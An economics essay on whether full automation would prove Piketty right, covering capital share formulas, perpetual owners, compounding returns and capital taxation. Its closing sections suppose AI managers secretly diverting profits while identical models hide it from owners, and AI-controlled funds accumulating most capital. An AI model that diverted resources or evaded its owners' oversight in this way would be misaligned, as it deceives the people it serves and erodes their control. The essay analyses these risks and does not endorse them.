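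Piketty also argued that capital's share of national income would rise. That share equals r × β, where r is the return on capital and β is the value of all capital divided by yearly income. In the long run β approaches s / g, where s is the share of income that people save after replacing worn-out capital and g is the economy's growth rate. With saving of 10 percent and growth of 1.5 percent, β would be nearly 7. At a 5 percent return, about a third of all income would go to owners of capital.

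Critics object that r and s would not stay fixed. Arnott and colleagues cite a model by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith in which people save less as growth slows, so β need not rise much. The return on capital also usually falls as capital accumulates. If β rose from 6 to 7 but r fell from 5 to 4 percent, capital's share would drop from 30 to 28 percent.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel make this last objection central to their account of the past. They compare capital to hammers, which lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them. Accumulating more capital has therefore tended to raise wages and limit inequality. They cite a review of 77 studies which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. This is a strong objection to Piketty's theory as an account of the past, although it doesn't rule out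 other reasons for rising inequality.

### Owners that never die

Some owners avoid most of the losses that shrink family fortunes. An index fund, which buys shares in every company on a list, closely resembles the investor in the earlier example. It replaces companies as they leave the list. But the fund holds the shares for its investors, who can withdraw their money or die. The fund's managers usually vote the shares, so their influence can persist even though the wealth belongs to a changing group of investors.

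A university endowment has no heirs to divide it and can spend part of its returns and reinvest the rest. Piketty found that the largest American endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, and attributed this to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

American charitable foundations generally have to pay out at least 5 percent of their assets each year. A foundation that earns 7 percent can keep at most 2 percent, which inflation may cancel. If it earned 50 percent, it would have to pay out only a tenth of its gain. Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5 percent, so the rule would hardly limit a foundation's growth.

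Family trusts can give descendants an income without letting them spend or divide the capital. In the formula above, such a trust limits c and keeps the heirs' shares together. Its managers can still invest badly, and governments can change the law, as most Western countries did between one and two centuries ago when they abolished the fee tail, an older arrangement that kept land within one family.

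Foundations that own operating companies are also perpetual owners, but many of them depend on a single business. An owner that is both perpetual and diversified can survive the death of heirs and the failure of any one firm.

### How full automation could make inequality compound

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about a future in which machines can do all the work. Adding robots would then no longer require more people to operate them, so accumulating capital would no longer lower its return. Suppose $100 million of capital earns $5 million, a 5 percent return. If doubling the capital cuts the return to 2 percent, owners' income falls to $4 million. If the return stays at 5 percent, their income doubles to $10 million. With full automation, Trammell and Patel expect capital's share of income to approach 100 percent. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo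 argue more modestly in *Uneven Growth* (2021) that automation in general raises inequality partly by increasing income from capital.

Income would then be about as unequal as ownership. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel estimate it at above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. They expect automation to raise the value of these shares more than that of ordinary houses, which make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans.

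Small differences in saving would then compound. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn 20 percent a year on it, but one reinvests 90 percent of its income and the other reinvests 50 percent. Their fortunes grow by 18 and 10 percent a year. After 50 years, the first family is 33 times as rich as the second. Neither family has wages that could narrow the gap.

Differences in returns would widen the gap further. Many of the fastest-growing companies are private, and only large investors can buy into them early. Private firms held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and 19 percent when Trammell and Patel wrote. Founders and early employees now receive much of the gain from new companies, which lets new fortunes overtake old ones. If AI systems founded these companies, that gain would go to whoever owned the AI.

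Owners would also have to avoid ruin. If an investment doubles the money put into it 60 percent of the time and loses it all otherwise, someone who stakes everything each year will have the highest average wealth but will almost certainly go bankrupt. Staking half each year makes a typical fortune shrink by about 3 percent a year, while staking a fifth makes it grow by about 2 percent. The Kelly rule gives the stake that maximizes long-run growth, which in this case is a fifth. Trammell and Patel conclude that in the long run nearly everything would belong to owners who started rich, saved heavily and took about this much risk.

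They think a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries, would be nearly the only way to prevent extreme inequality. But high returns would make such a tax harder to enforce. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. At a 5 percent return, that country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years. At a 100 percent return, it would take about seven months.

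### Replies to Trammell and Patel

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) separates the essay's claim that labour's share of income will go to zero from its claim that a global tax on capital is then essentially the only remedy for extreme inequality. Either claim could be wrong even if the other is right. If people kept paying for things that only other people could provide, wages could remain a large share of income even with very capable AI. If labour's share did fall to zero, governments could still tax consumption and share the proceeds. Trammell and Patel accept that this would equalize incomes after tax, but ownership of capital would stay concentrated, and so might political power.

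Some of the causes of decline that Arnott and colleagues list would also remain. Rich people would still have children, give to charity and make enemies. Trammell and Patel reply that owners would protect their fortunes more carefully, because a family that spent its capital could not rebuild it from wages. That is plausible, but every generation would have to accept this restraint or be held to it by a trust. Governments could also limit saving directly. Trammell and Patel suggest a minimum spending rule for individuals, much like the one for foundations.

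They are fairly optimistic that democracy could survive the loss of labour's economic value, because ordinary people could still do enough damage to demand a say. A reader, apparently one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, replies in a comment beneath the essay that this ability to do damage would give governments a reason to control or reduce the human population. The reader also thinks human owners would lose their capital to AI systems, which would understand new kinds of assets sooner than people could.

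### Owning a company without understanding it

Shares give their owner a claim on profits, a vote in board elections and an asset to sell. If AI managers knew far more about the business than its shareholders did, as Patel expects, the shareholders would still have all three, but the vote would be worth much less.

A small diversion of profits would be hard to notice and could become very large. Suppose a company could grow by 10 percent a year, but its AI managers divert 2 percentage points of that growth to purposes the owners never chose. After 50 years, the owners would have only 40 percent of what they could have had. They would still be much richer than when they started, so they might never suspect anything.

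Owners could detect the diversion by comparing the company with its rivals, but only if the rivals behaved differently. If all the companies used the same AI model and each diverted the same 2 points, they would all look normal.

Diversification protects owners from the failure of any one company, but it weakens supervision further because they have less reason to watch each one. Suppose a $1 million investigation would recover $20 million for a company. A shareholder with 1 percent of the shares would gain only $200,000 and so would not pay for it alone, whereas a family with half the shares would gain $10 million. Large funds could share the cost of supervision among many investors, but they would probably use AI for it and would then have to supervise that AI too.

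### If an AI system controlled the assets

AI systems are not legal persons, so they can't own shares in their own name. But an AI system could control assets that belong to a trust, foundation or company, if the people formally in charge always approved its decisions. Most hazard rates for individual companies would hardly matter to an AI system that controlled a diversified fund, because the fund could own both the firms that failed and the firms that replaced them. The AI system would also have no heirs or retirement to pay for.

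Such funds could come to own most capital if they earned higher returns than people did. Suppose the funds start with 1 percent of all capital and earn 12 percent a year, while everyone else earns 8 percent, and both reinvest everything. The funds' share reaches 28 percent after a century and 70 percent after 150 years. Trammell and Patel expect people to be able to buy equally good AI investment advice, which would remove the difference in returns, but only if the advisers serve their clients.

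A fund of this kind would still have to pay taxes, replace its AI model from time to time and keep the approval of its human trustees. A legislature could also require it to pay out a large share of its assets or close by a fixed date. These limits could apply even without a competitor defeating the fund, but only if governments were able and willing to enforce them.
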